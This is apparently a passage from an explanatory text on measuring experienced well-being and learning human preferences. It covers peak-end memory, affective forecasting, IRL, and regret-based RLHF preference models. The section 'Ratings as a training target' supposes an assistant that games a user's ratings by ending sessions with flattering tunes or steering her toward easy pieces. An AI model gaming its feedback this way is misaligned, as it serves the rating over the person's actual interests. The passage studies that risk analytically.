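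The neglect of duration is therefore the more robust of the two findings, and it extends to effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants gave ratings during and after a demanding mental task. The average, peak and final ratings during the task each helped to predict how much effort they remembered, but the total did not. Shadmehr (2013) describes an experiment in which people exerted force with the hand and preferred a longer effort that tapered off to a shorter one that stopped abruptly. If Mira reports after a rehearsal how tiring the ride was, her answer may depend more on the last hill than on the distance. A learner that used such reports to estimate her effort cost C would underestimate how much the length of a ride adds to it.

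*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak and end of an event lose their influence on how people remember it somewhere between three and seven weeks afterwards. People then rely more on general knowledge, such as what holidays are usually like. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long after the event it was given.

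### Sampling ordinary days

Laboratory episodes are short and mostly involve one kind of feeling. To study ordinary life, psychologists use experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times to report how they feel at that moment. The average of many reports estimates how good a stretch of life was without relying on memory.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in four samples. Participants received four or five prompts a day for four weeks and rated how happy they felt from 1 to 6. The average of these ratings explained 46 per cent of the variation between people in their later responses to the statement "In general, I feel happy". Adding each person's best and last moments raised this to 48 per cent. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate their own average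 rating, the actual average explained 55 per cent of the variation. Single best and last moments then added nothing detectable, though the best day or week added a little.

Peaks and endings thus seem to matter much less over a month of ordinary life than over 90 seconds of cold water, and the wording of the question can reduce their influence further. But people still misremembered the four weeks, recalling them as happier and considerably more anxious than they had reported at the time.

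These data are hard to collect. Four weeks of prompts interrupt each participant 112 to 140 times, and participants gave usable answers to roughly 44 to 67 per cent of the prompts, depending on the sample, despite raffles, payments and course credit. About four in five participants were women, and in two of the samples the average age was 21. Missing moments can bias the results as much as missing people. In these studies the last prompt came no later than 6.30 pm, so a study on the same schedule would record nothing about Mira's evenings with the cello. Even with later prompts, she would be more likely to answer while scrolling on her phone than while playing.

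The Day Reconstruction Method, which Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, avoids the interruptions. People divide the previous day into episodes and write down when each began and ended, what they were doing and with whom, and how they felt. Mira's half-hour would get its own entry, and because each episode's length is recorded, researchers can weight the feelings by time. In one such study across three national samples, which *End-of-visit experience* also describes, this weighted average was the best predictor of how people judged the day as a whole, and endings hardly mattered.

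The method still depends on memory, although only of yesterday and of one episode at a time. It also takes a long time to complete, and the day it covers may be unusual. An assistant could combine the two methods, using an occasional diary to find which parts of the day its prompts miss.

### What a rating of 6 means

Adding up ratings is valid only if the answers are honest, the scale has a true zero, and its steps are equal. Pain has a natural zero, the absence of pain, but a happiness scale from 1 to 6 does not. Suppose Mira gives a rating every ten minutes. An hour of scrolling at 3 adds up to 18, which beats half an hour of practice at 5, which adds up to 15. But if 3 is really her neutral point, we should subtract 3 from each rating, and the totals become 0 for scrolling and 6 for practice. Averaging the ratings avoids this problem, but only because it ignores how long each activity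 lasts.

Ratings are as hard to compare between people as attendance records are. Tom may rate an evening 6 when Mira, feeling exactly the same, would rate it 4. The sugar-solution ratings suggest that people use scales in broadly similar ways for simple sensations, but it is less clear that they do so for an evening of music.

Even one person's ratings can drift. If Mira rated practice at 5 last year and rates it at 4 now, she may enjoy it less, or a wonderful concert may have raised her standard for a 5. Asking her to re-rate a few fixed reference experiences from time to time would help distinguish these explanations, as long as her enjoyment of those experiences had not changed too.

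Asking people to rate an experience as it happens may also change it. In a second version of the cold-water experiment, without the dial, 24 of 37 participants still chose the long trial. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that Fredrickson and Kahneman's film viewers gave similar overall evaluations whether or not they had rated each moment. So the running ratings did not create the pattern in memory. But these comparisons cannot show whether the moments themselves felt the same, because the people who gave no running ratings left no record of them. In the colonoscopy trial, the researchers used the ratings partly to distract patients from noticing which ending they were getting. Being asked for a rating could ruin a passage of music for someone absorbed in it, though it is probably harmless to someone waiting for a bus.

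The most basic limitation of a momentary rating is that it covers only what the question asks about. Someone working through a difficult passage for the twentieth time may give "I feel happy" a low score, although she is doing exactly what she wants and thinks it worthwhile. A designer can add a question about how worthwhile the moment seems, but no amount of sampling will settle how much each of the two ratings should count. Momentary ratings also miss the worth of some achievements, because there is no moment at which a person feels it.

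### Which self a helper should serve

Kahneman later described the conflict as between an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and a remembering self, which keeps the memories and makes the decisions. The two selves are a metaphor for two ways of evaluating one person's life.

He originally argued for valuing an experience by how it felt from moment to moment. A pain that a patient later forgets still hurt for as long as it lasted. The remembering self hardly registers duration, although almost everyone agrees, when asked directly, that ten minutes of pain is worse than five. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes him as saying that "Confusing experience with the memory of it is a compelling cognitive illusion." On this account, a helper who relies on memory judges a whole experience by a few of its moments.

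One reply is that memories have effects of their own. Patients who remembered their colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences were less likely to return for another than those who ranked it the mildest (45 per cent against 64 per cent), and a repeat examination can detect cancer early. Someone who values experience moment by moment can accept this, because dread before the next examination and illness later in life also consist of moments and belong in a complete sum. Reducing them could easily justify a few minutes of mild discomfort.

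A deeper reply is that people care about things that a sum of moments leaves out. They often want an episode to improve as it goes on, which isn't obviously a mistake. Mira may look back on the month in which she learned the sonata as the best of her year, although most of its evenings were irritating. She may remember the irritation accurately but judge the month by what she achieved. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman asks readers to imagine a holiday after which they will lose all their photographs and take a drug that erases every memory of it. Many people say they would plan a different holiday, and some would not bother to go, which suggests that they don't travel only for the moments themselves.

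Kahneman and colleagues, who ran the cold-water study, saw that this creates a dilemma about consent for doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only benefit was a better memory. Yet patients who had been through both versions would tend to choose the longer one, and we normally give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description. The researchers left open which preference should take priority.

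Kahneman later changed his mind about well-being. In the same 2011 book, he writes that people's goals matter so much to what they do and feel that well-being cannot be defined by experience alone. He also rejects defining it only by how people feel when they think about their lives, and settles on a hybrid that counts both selves. The hybrid is more plausible than either view it replaces, but it doesn't specify how to weigh one self against the other. It seems right that Mira, with both kinds of record in front of her, should decide how many dull evenings a sonata is worth.

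### Ratings as a training target

A researcher who only wants to describe people's lives can often tolerate the gap between memory and experience, because the two usually agree fairly well. The gap matters more when a system is trained to raise the rating, because training will favor whatever raises it most easily.

Suppose an assistant plans Mira's half-hour in six five-minute parts and asks her at the end how it went. Her answer is 0.6 times her average enjoyment, plus 0.2 times her enjoyment of the best part and 0.2 times her enjoyment of the last. As long as the best part's score stays the same, improving a middle part by one point raises her answer by 0.6/6, or 0.1, while improving the last part by one point raises it by 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. The assistant gains three times as much from improving the ending. In an hour-long session with twelve parts, it would gain five times as much. The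 assistant could learn to raise Mira's ratings by finishing every session with an easy, flattering tune and neglecting the rest.

A final rating may also fail to reflect how long a task took. If an assistant takes Mira through a tax form in forty minutes when twenty would have been enough, and the work is equally tedious throughout, the average, peak and final levels of tedium are unchanged. Training a system on her final rating therefore doesn't reward it for saving her the twenty minutes. The designer would have to record the time and count it separately.

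Asking for an average, as Scharbert and colleagues did, should make endings less influential, and occasional prompts during a session would reveal whether the ratings had risen while the experience had not. It would also help to store with each rating what the question was and how long after the event Mira answered it, so that the learner does not treat a feeling, a memory and an overall judgement as three readings of one quantity. (A rating given once the consequences are known is different again.)

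Replacing final ratings with momentary ones would not solve the problem, because a system can exploit those too. Hard passages feel bad while Mira is practising them, so an assistant trained to raise her ratings from minute to minute would steer her towards pieces she can already play, and she would never learn the sonata.

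## Expected satisfaction and what follows attainment

When Mira decides to learn a sonata, she can only predict how it will feel to be able to play it. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. They test them by asking people how they will feel about an outcome, then comparing the answers with reports from people who have experienced it. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, and Mira needs to know both to decide how much work to put into the sonata.

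### Tenure, break-ups and an election

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) studied predicted and actual happiness after decisions on tenure, the permanent post that an American university grants or refuses an assistant professor after several years. They wrote to current assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin, and to former ones whose cases the university had decided in the previous ten years. The 33 current assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be, from 1 to 7, at various times after getting tenure and after being refused it. The 47 people who had received tenure and the 20 who had not rated how happy they were.

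| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5, tenure granted | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Years 1–5, tenure refused | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years 6–10, tenure granted | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years 6–10, tenure refused | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected the tenure decision to make a difference of 2.48 points over the first five years, nearly five times the actual difference of 0.53 between people who were granted tenure and people who were refused it. Their forecasts for the next five years were about right. However, only seven of the people refused tenure were in their first five years, and the errors for that period were barely statistically significant. The forecasts and the reports also came from different people. Those who would have been most upset by a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, and so may be underrepresented among the people refused.

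A study of students had the same weakness but a larger sample. The 194 who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 out of 7 two months after one. The 36 whose relationships had ended within the past two months rated their happiness 5.42, about the same as everyone else. Students without a partner, by contrast, correctly predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship.

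Gilbert and his collaborators questioned voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but it was 5.33. They also had not predicted that they would come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, who had not yet taken office.

Gilbert and colleagues attribute part of the error to "immune neglect", people's failure to foresee that they will explain away their disappointments. In one experiment, women students applied for a small paid job and all received a rejection letter. Some believed that one person had made the decision using barely relevant questions, while others believed that a panel of three well-informed people had agreed on it. Both groups had predicted that rejection would lower their happiness by about 2 points out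 of 10. Ten minutes after the letter, happiness had fallen by 1.26 points among those rejected by the panel and had not fallen among those rejected by one person.

### How much of the error comes from the question

A forecaster has just been imagining the event, but someone reporting her general happiness months later may not be thinking about it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that this difference makes forecasts look less accurate than they are. Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, they had 394 students predict how happy they would be just after a victory for Barack Obama. Half predicted their happiness "in general", and half predicted their happiness about the result. The wording made almost no difference to the forecasts.

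Students' reports after the election differed greatly depending on which question they answered. Those who rated their general happiness showed the usual pattern, with supporters of the losing candidate, John McCain, much happier than they had predicted. But among students who rated their happiness about the result, McCain supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. Forecasts correlated with later feelings about the result at 0.89, and with later general happiness at only 0.30.

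In a separate group of students, at least three-quarters of those who answered the "in general" question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when thinking about the result. Levine and colleagues then tried to clarify the question for students awaiting an exam grade by first asking how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among those who got a lower grade than expected, this cut the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale. The unclear question therefore explains much but not all of the error.

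Their meta-analysis of 84 studies found the same pattern. When researchers asked about general happiness after a delay, people had overestimated the event's effect by 0.80 standard deviations. When researchers asked about the event itself, the overestimate was close to zero immediately afterward and 0.37 after a delay, which was not clearly different from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the meta-analysis left out many contrary studies, used a faulty classification, miscoded some results and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. Levine's group later made the recommended changes and found the same pattern. The job experiment is still hard to explain on the group's account, because applicants' first ratings after reading the letter fell by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, although they had predicted a fall of about 2.1. Levine's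 group classifies that experiment as having a delay, but its rules count even a few intervening questions as a delay.

This dispute matters less for preference learning than it might seem. Suppose Mira correctly predicts that her happiness will drop from its usual 6 out of 10 to 2 whenever she thinks about a failed audition. If she thinks about it for a tenth of her waking life, her average happiness will be 5.6. But if she decides as though the feeling would last all day, she will give the audition ten times too much weight, even though she predicted the feeling correctly. Levine and colleagues show that people can forecast their general mood better when they understand the question, but not that people use those better forecasts when they choose.

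A choice therefore lets a learner infer at most how satisfied the person expected to be. If an assistant professor gives up her weekends for six years to get tenure, the size of the sacrifice shows how much she expected tenure to matter. A learner that treats the sacrifice as a measure of how much tenure will improve her life will repeat any error in her forecast. It will also credit any system that raises her expectations, even if the outcome is no better.

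### How satisfaction changes after the event

Forecasts can fail because people adapt, meaning that an event's effect on their happiness fades. The most famous evidence is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978). They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday things such as talking with a friend.

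The study cannot show that nothing changes happiness for long, though people often cite it as proof. A sample of 22 winners is too small to rule out a benefit large enough to matter. Nobody had measured the participants' happiness beforehand, so the study could not show whether anyone adapted. The paralysed participants' average rating was 2.96, well below the comparison group's.

In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared large winners with players who had had the same chance of winning. Because luck decided who got the money, differences between the groups can be attributed to the prizes. Large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of the effect fading. Their effects on happiness and mental health were significantly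 smaller.

Researchers can't randomly assign marriages or layoffs, so they study these events using panel surveys, which question the same people every year. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener, Georgellis and Lucas used twenty years of German data. On average, the results were consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off, but men who remained unemployed showed little sign of adapting. Lucas found in 2007 that long-term disability also lowered life satisfaction lastingly. An average that shows no lasting change can hide the fact that marriage made some people lastingly happier and others lastingly less happy.

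Most of this evidence concerns life satisfaction, a judgement about one's life as a whole, which can differ from how people feel from moment to moment. *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and Weimann, 2010) used the Day Reconstruction Method to compare employed and unemployed people in Germany. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse during similar activities. But while employed people were at work, the unemployed did things that were more enjoyable than working, so the two groups' average feelings over the day were about the same. A helper who considered only those daily averages would see no reason to help the unemployed find work.

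The Swedish winners may show a difference in the other direction, with a lasting gain in life satisfaction and a smaller gain in happiness. The tenure study cannot separate the two, because its single happiness question correlated at 0.86 with a set of life satisfaction questions. Measuring experienced value after attainment requires repeated reports of ordinary days.

### The pleasure of looking forward

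People get some of the enjoyment of a goal before they attain it. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), George Loewenstein asked students the most they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, at delays from zero to ten years. They offered the most for a kiss in three days, apparently because they wanted time to look forward to it. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock years away than an immediate one, since they would dread the delayed shock for years. The payments were hypothetical, but they are hard to explain with an ordinary discount factor, which would make both the kiss and the shock matter less with each day of delay.

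Anticipated satisfaction is a belief about the future, whereas the pleasure of anticipation is an experience people have while they wait. Expecting more satisfaction makes the wait more pleasant, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why people overestimate how long a good event will please them. Someone who overestimates how much they will enjoy a concert can therefore still enjoy the month before it more because of that expectation.

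Imagine Mira signs up to give a small recital in 30 weeks. The table shows how much better each part makes her life compared with the same period without a recital.

| Part | Experienced value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Practising, after subtracting effort | 2 a week for 30 weeks | 60 |
| Looking forward | 1 a week for 30 weeks | 30 |
| The recital | 10, once | 10 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 4 in the first week, then half as much each week | 8 |

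Of the 108 points in total, 90 come before she performs in public. If the hall flooded on the last day, she would be disappointed, but she would already have had those 90. From the second week after a successful recital, she gets fewer points from it each week than she did while preparing. Someone who surveyed her then might conclude that success had made her less happy.

If a learner assigned all 108 points to having given the recital, an assistant acting on that estimate would look for the quickest way for her to give one. It might book her a slot tomorrow with a piece she already knows, which would give her 18 points. The weeks of work are good in themselves, so the learner would have to assign them their own reward. In the earlier example of the wedding arrangement, by contrast, her work made the result worth more to her.

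A learner that sees only Mira's decision to sign up cannot infer this breakdown, because she could have made the same good choice for the wrong reasons. She might have given no thought to the practising and expected 10 from the recital, followed by 4 a week for 20 weeks, for a total forecast of 90.

### Inferring rewards from someone who is still learning

People who make the same choice repeatedly can correct their forecasts. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while that person is still learning them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person already acts more or less optimally. The paper's example is a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres and has not yet found out that she likes thrillers best.

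Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a person who acts repeatedly under a fixed reward function and sees the exact reward after each action. A predictor sees only the actions and has to estimate the rewards. To prove anything, the researchers have to assume something about how the person improves, and they consider two possibilities.

One is that she has "no regret" in the technical sense, meaning that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Regret is the difference between the total reward she would have got by always taking the best action and the total she did get. If her total regret after T steps is at most √T, for instance, her average regret per step is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

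Under this assumption, the predictor can identify good actions simply by guessing, at each step, that whatever she did last time is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from following those guesses is at most 1 plus her own regret. In problems with several states, the predictor guesses her last action in each state, and the 1 in this bound becomes the number of states.

But the predictor cannot in general learn how much better the best action is. The proof considers someone who always takes the same action. If Mira practises every evening, practising and scrolling might be worth 0.5 each, or practising might be worth 1 and scrolling 0. She behaves the same way and has no regret in either case. The safest estimate is halfway between, with practising at 0.75 and scrolling at 0.25, and it is wrong by 0.25 every evening however long the predictor watches. An assistant that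 needs to know whether Mira would mind missing a practice session cannot tell from this record.

The alternative assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann choice rule, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true rewards fast enough. Her occasional choices of worse options then carry information about the gaps between rewards. The predictor counts how often she has taken each action and inverts the rule to estimate the rewards, fixing their sum by convention and taking β as known. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the predictor's total error stays within a limit. If the person's total error grows no faster than √T, and no action becomes vanishingly rare, the predictor's average error per step shrinks towards zero.

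Mira's original evenings show how slow this can be. After subtracting effort, practice is worth 3 points more to her than scrolling, but she starts by believing it is worth 1 point less. Suppose she learns the true difference after 50 evenings, β is 1, and her choices match their expected frequencies.

| Evenings since she found out | Share of all evenings spent practising | Inferred advantage of practice |
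|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −1.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 450 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 4,950 | 95% | 2.9 |

The last row is more than 13 years later. Giving recent evenings more weight would speed this up if the predictor knew roughly when she had stopped learning. The proven limit is also looser when she rarely takes some action, and it applies only once she has tried every action. A predictor may also be able to learn to match her choice probabilities with an error that grows only as √T, but this is an unproven conjecture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people have limited rationality and may never reach the perfect estimates that the Boltzmann model requires.

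### Choices people make only a few times

The guarantees describe what happens over many repetitions, but most people choose a career or a spouse only a few times. With regret of up to √T, the bound on the predictor's total shortfall after two choices is 1 + √2, or about 2.4. Since rewards between 0 and 1 already limit that shortfall to 2, the guarantee adds no information. The result for Boltzmann learners does not apply, because nobody tries every career.

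The assumption that each decision is followed by an exact reward is also doubtful. The effects of a career arrive over decades, mixed with those of everything else in a person's life, and people learn from them through memories that give too much weight to peaks and endings. People also adapt, so someone who judges a new job by its first month may be measuring a feeling that will be gone by the second year.

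The reward function may also change in response to the choice. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People also persist with a course of action because they have already invested in it, even when stopping would be better. A man who says after twenty years that he would marry the same woman again may have forecast well, or the marriage may have changed what he wants. His staying married fits both explanations. When choices change preferences, the predictor's estimates have no fixed reward to approach.

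For such choices, other people's experience is often better evidence than the person's own record. If Mira is thinking of leaving her job to play professionally, an assistant could find out how satisfied people who did this are with their lives and how their ordinary days feel. It would have to include those who gave up, since those still playing are disproportionately the ones it suited. Before deciding, Mira could also teach one pupil and play at weddings for a few months. This would give her dozens of chances to compare what she expected with what she felt, though it would not tell her what it is like to depend on the income.

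## What people express when they compare two clips of behaviour

Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour has to judge the behaviour before seeing its consequences. Developers often train robots and game-playing systems on such comparisons. They might show a rater two clips of a simulated van, each a few moves long, and ask which she prefers. Most clips stop well before the van reaches its destination. To learn from her answer, the system needs an assumption about how she weighs what she saw against what she expects to follow.

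### Two models of the rater

Most developers have assumed that only the rewards within the clip matter. Their sum, G, is the clip's partial return, and the partial-return model applies the Boltzmann choice rule to it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_A − G_B)))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning less departure from the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

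regret = V*(start) − [G + V*(end)]

Here V* is the value function for the best possible behaviour. The formula takes the best return available when the clip starts and subtracts what the clip earned plus the best return still available when it ends. Regret then replaces partial return in the choice rule, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(regret_B − regret_A)))

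Suppose the van receives a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal, so that V* is 10 − d at a distance of d steps. Two clips each start four steps from the goal and last two steps. In one the van drives straight towards the goal, and in the other it wanders and ends up no closer.

| | Direct clip | Wandering clip |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the end | 2 | 4 |
| Partial return G | −2 | −2 |
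| V* at the start | 6 | 6 |
| V* at the end | 8 | 6 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |

The partial-return model predicts indifference. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that the rater will prefer the direct clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent. The effort is the same in both clips, but the regret model assumes she judges it by where each van ends up.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Suppose a rater compares one evening of Mira practising while rusty, with a reward of 1, and one evening of her scrolling, with a reward of 2. Two more evenings remain in the week. Under the partial return model, the rater prefers scrolling with probability 0.73. But if Mira practises, she can earn 8 over the remaining two evenings, compared with 5 if she scrolls, so the totals are 9 and 7. A rater who knows what practice leads to will prefer it with probability 0.88.

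Regret also allows for clips that start in different situations. Knox and colleagues describe a car that escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape, and another that starts safely but is speeding towards a wall when the clip ends. The second has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but few people would call it better driving.

Where luck affects the outcome, the full version of the model sums V*(state) − Q*(state, action) over the steps of the clip. Q* is the expected return from taking that action and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

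### Fifty raters and a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The raters first learned to drive a van around a grid of streets, with rewards presented as sums of money. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each rater then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips from a 10-by-10 map. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 raters.

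Each model's score was its average loss on comparisons it had not seen. A lower loss means the model gave people's actual answers a higher probability. The regret model's loss was 0.57 (an average probability of about 57 per cent) and the partial-return model's was 0.62 (about 54 per cent), while guessing would give 0.69 (50 per cent). Regret therefore described the answers better, but it still left most of their variation unexplained. Some of that is unavoidable because raters could answer "same", and no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

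A more direct test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Raters' answers still depended on how much V* changed between the start and end of each clip, with correlations of at least 0.3, so the raters were evidently considering more than what happened within the clip.

The choice of model also affected what a system learned from the answers. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but with roughly 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had even collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, which without them led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

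The researchers taught all the raters the rewards, so the study shows how people turn known rewards into comparisons. That is only part of the problem when nobody knows what a rater wants. The raters also didn't bear the costs themselves. They could see that a brick road was expensive without feeling any effort, so they may have found it easier to disregard the cost than someone pedalling over the bricks would.

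### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask what a learner could recover if raters followed one of the models exactly and compared every possible pair of clips an unlimited number of times. They call a model identifiable if the learner always ends up with a reward function that has the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

The regret model passes this test. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips that raters rank highest show which actions are best in each situation. The partial-return model can fail the test in three ways.

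If raters compare clips by partial return and answer without noise, their preferences can fail to identify the better action. Suppose a safe action has a return of 0, while a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. With a prize of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is better than the safe action, but with a prize of 9 it is worth −0.5 and is worse. In both cases, raters prefer the winning clip to the safe clip and the safe clip to the losing clip, so their answers can't be used to tell whether to gamble.

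Another failure occurs in tasks that can end at different times. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the partial return of all two-step clips by 4 and leaves every comparison between them unchanged. But the van in the earlier example would now get a reward of 1 for each step instead of -1, and its best plan would be to drive forever without reaching the goal.

The third failure concerns clips of a single step, where partial return is the immediate reward and the discount factor γ does not affect the comparison. In Mira's case, practising is the better plan at γ = 0.5 and scrolling is the better plan at γ = 0.2. Comparing single evenings by partial return would give the same answers at both values, while comparing them by regret would reverse the preference.

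The regret result assumes that raters judge by regret, and it guarantees only that the recovered reward function leads to the right behaviour. That does not settle how much each reward matters to the person. An observer of someone with no regret, in the last section's sense, had the same difficulty. The recovered function also would not show whether a cost of 1 per step stood for fatigue, boredom or petrol.

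### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If raters judge by regret, developers who assumed partial return have misinterpreted their data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the function they fit in this case approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(state, action) − V*(state), which is how much worse an action is than the best one.

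For the van, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and needs another to undo it. Arriving at the goal also has an advantage of 0, since the van was already expected to get there. Someone who read these advantages as rewards would wrongly conclude that driving towards the goal takes no effort and reaching it brings no benefit, when each step has an effort cost of 1 and arriving brings a payment of 10.

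The van would still drive well. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so the route with the highest total is the best route. The van would also learn that route faster than from the true rewards, because each step's score already reflects its effect on the future. Subtracting V* is equivalent to potential-based shaping, the method Dayan used to model pleasure, with V* as the potential. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why systems trained on the wrong model of raters have performed so well.

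Errors in the fitted function can spoil this result. If they make some loop of moves worth slightly more than 0, the van gains by circling forever, and if every loop is worth less than 0, it always tries to end the trip. The researchers compared this approach with choosing the action with the highest fitted advantage at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's value predicted which would do better. Adding examples of what happens after a trip has ended, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

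The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers usually train them as if each reply were a complete task, which amounts to setting γ to 0, even though the conversation continues. The partial-return model does not justify this. If raters judge by regret, however, a reply's score already includes the effect they expect it to have on the rest of the conversation, so it makes sense to choose the reply with the highest score. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to unfinished chains of reasoning. People may prefer a fragment that has received no reward so far because they expect it to end well, and may reverse their preference if they expect it to go wrong.

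### Learning the behaviour directly

If comparisons already indicate which actions are best, a system may not need a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, directly from the comparisons. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards variety in behaviour. In this form, an action's optimal advantage equals α · log π*(action | state), where π* is the best policy and α controls how much variety it keeps.

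This expresses the regret model in terms of the policy's probabilities. Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and a policy gives both moves in clip A a probability of 0.8 and the two moves in clip B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.64 for A and 0.16 for B, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16), or 0.8. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the raters' answers as closely as possible.

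In most conditions across six simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat systems that first learn a reward function, and it used about a fifth of the parameters and took less time. However, a computer generated the comparisons from regret, so these results don't test whether people compare clips by regret. With small sets of human comparisons, the method did best on one task and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the data for the second task did not fit the regret model because one person had labelled them using rules planned in advance. The method also requires an assumed discount factor for the rater. Later researchers have built on the method. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adds safety constraints.

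A policy is enough for a system that will keep doing the same task under the same conditions, but it is less useful when costs change. If someone repaves a street, a learner that has learned the cost of each surface can work out a new route, while one that has learned only a policy may need new comparisons. An assistant that learned only a policy from Mira's evenings would have no separate estimate of effort that it could lower when she leaves the cello out.

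### Training raters to fit the model

Another way to close the gap is to change how raters answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer raters in the delivery game towards each preference model without changing the rewards the raters had learned. The table shows whether these raters' answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a comparison group's did.

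| What the researchers did | Raters per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught raters to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it, then switched to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Only the last three methods are practical, since a developer who could display the true scores would not need raters. Regret training may have failed in the new game because of fatigue, as those raters reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to change, because untrained raters already fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

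For the rewording, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They intended this last question to make raters judge the expected result of a clip with its luck included. That is a third model, which differs from regret only when chance is involved. The question instead shifted answers significantly towards regret. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first rewording experiment for inattention or poor understanding, so the exact effects are uncertain.

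The experiments still show that people with the same rewards in mind can give different answers because of their training or the question. Treating one set of answers as "the" preference discards that information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting several sets. For example, judgements of outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judgements of decisions would show that buying a ticket is a bad idea. But when researchers don't already know what raters want, a close fit between the model and trained raters' answers may show only that the raters learned to apply the model.

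### When the rater doesn't know the best course

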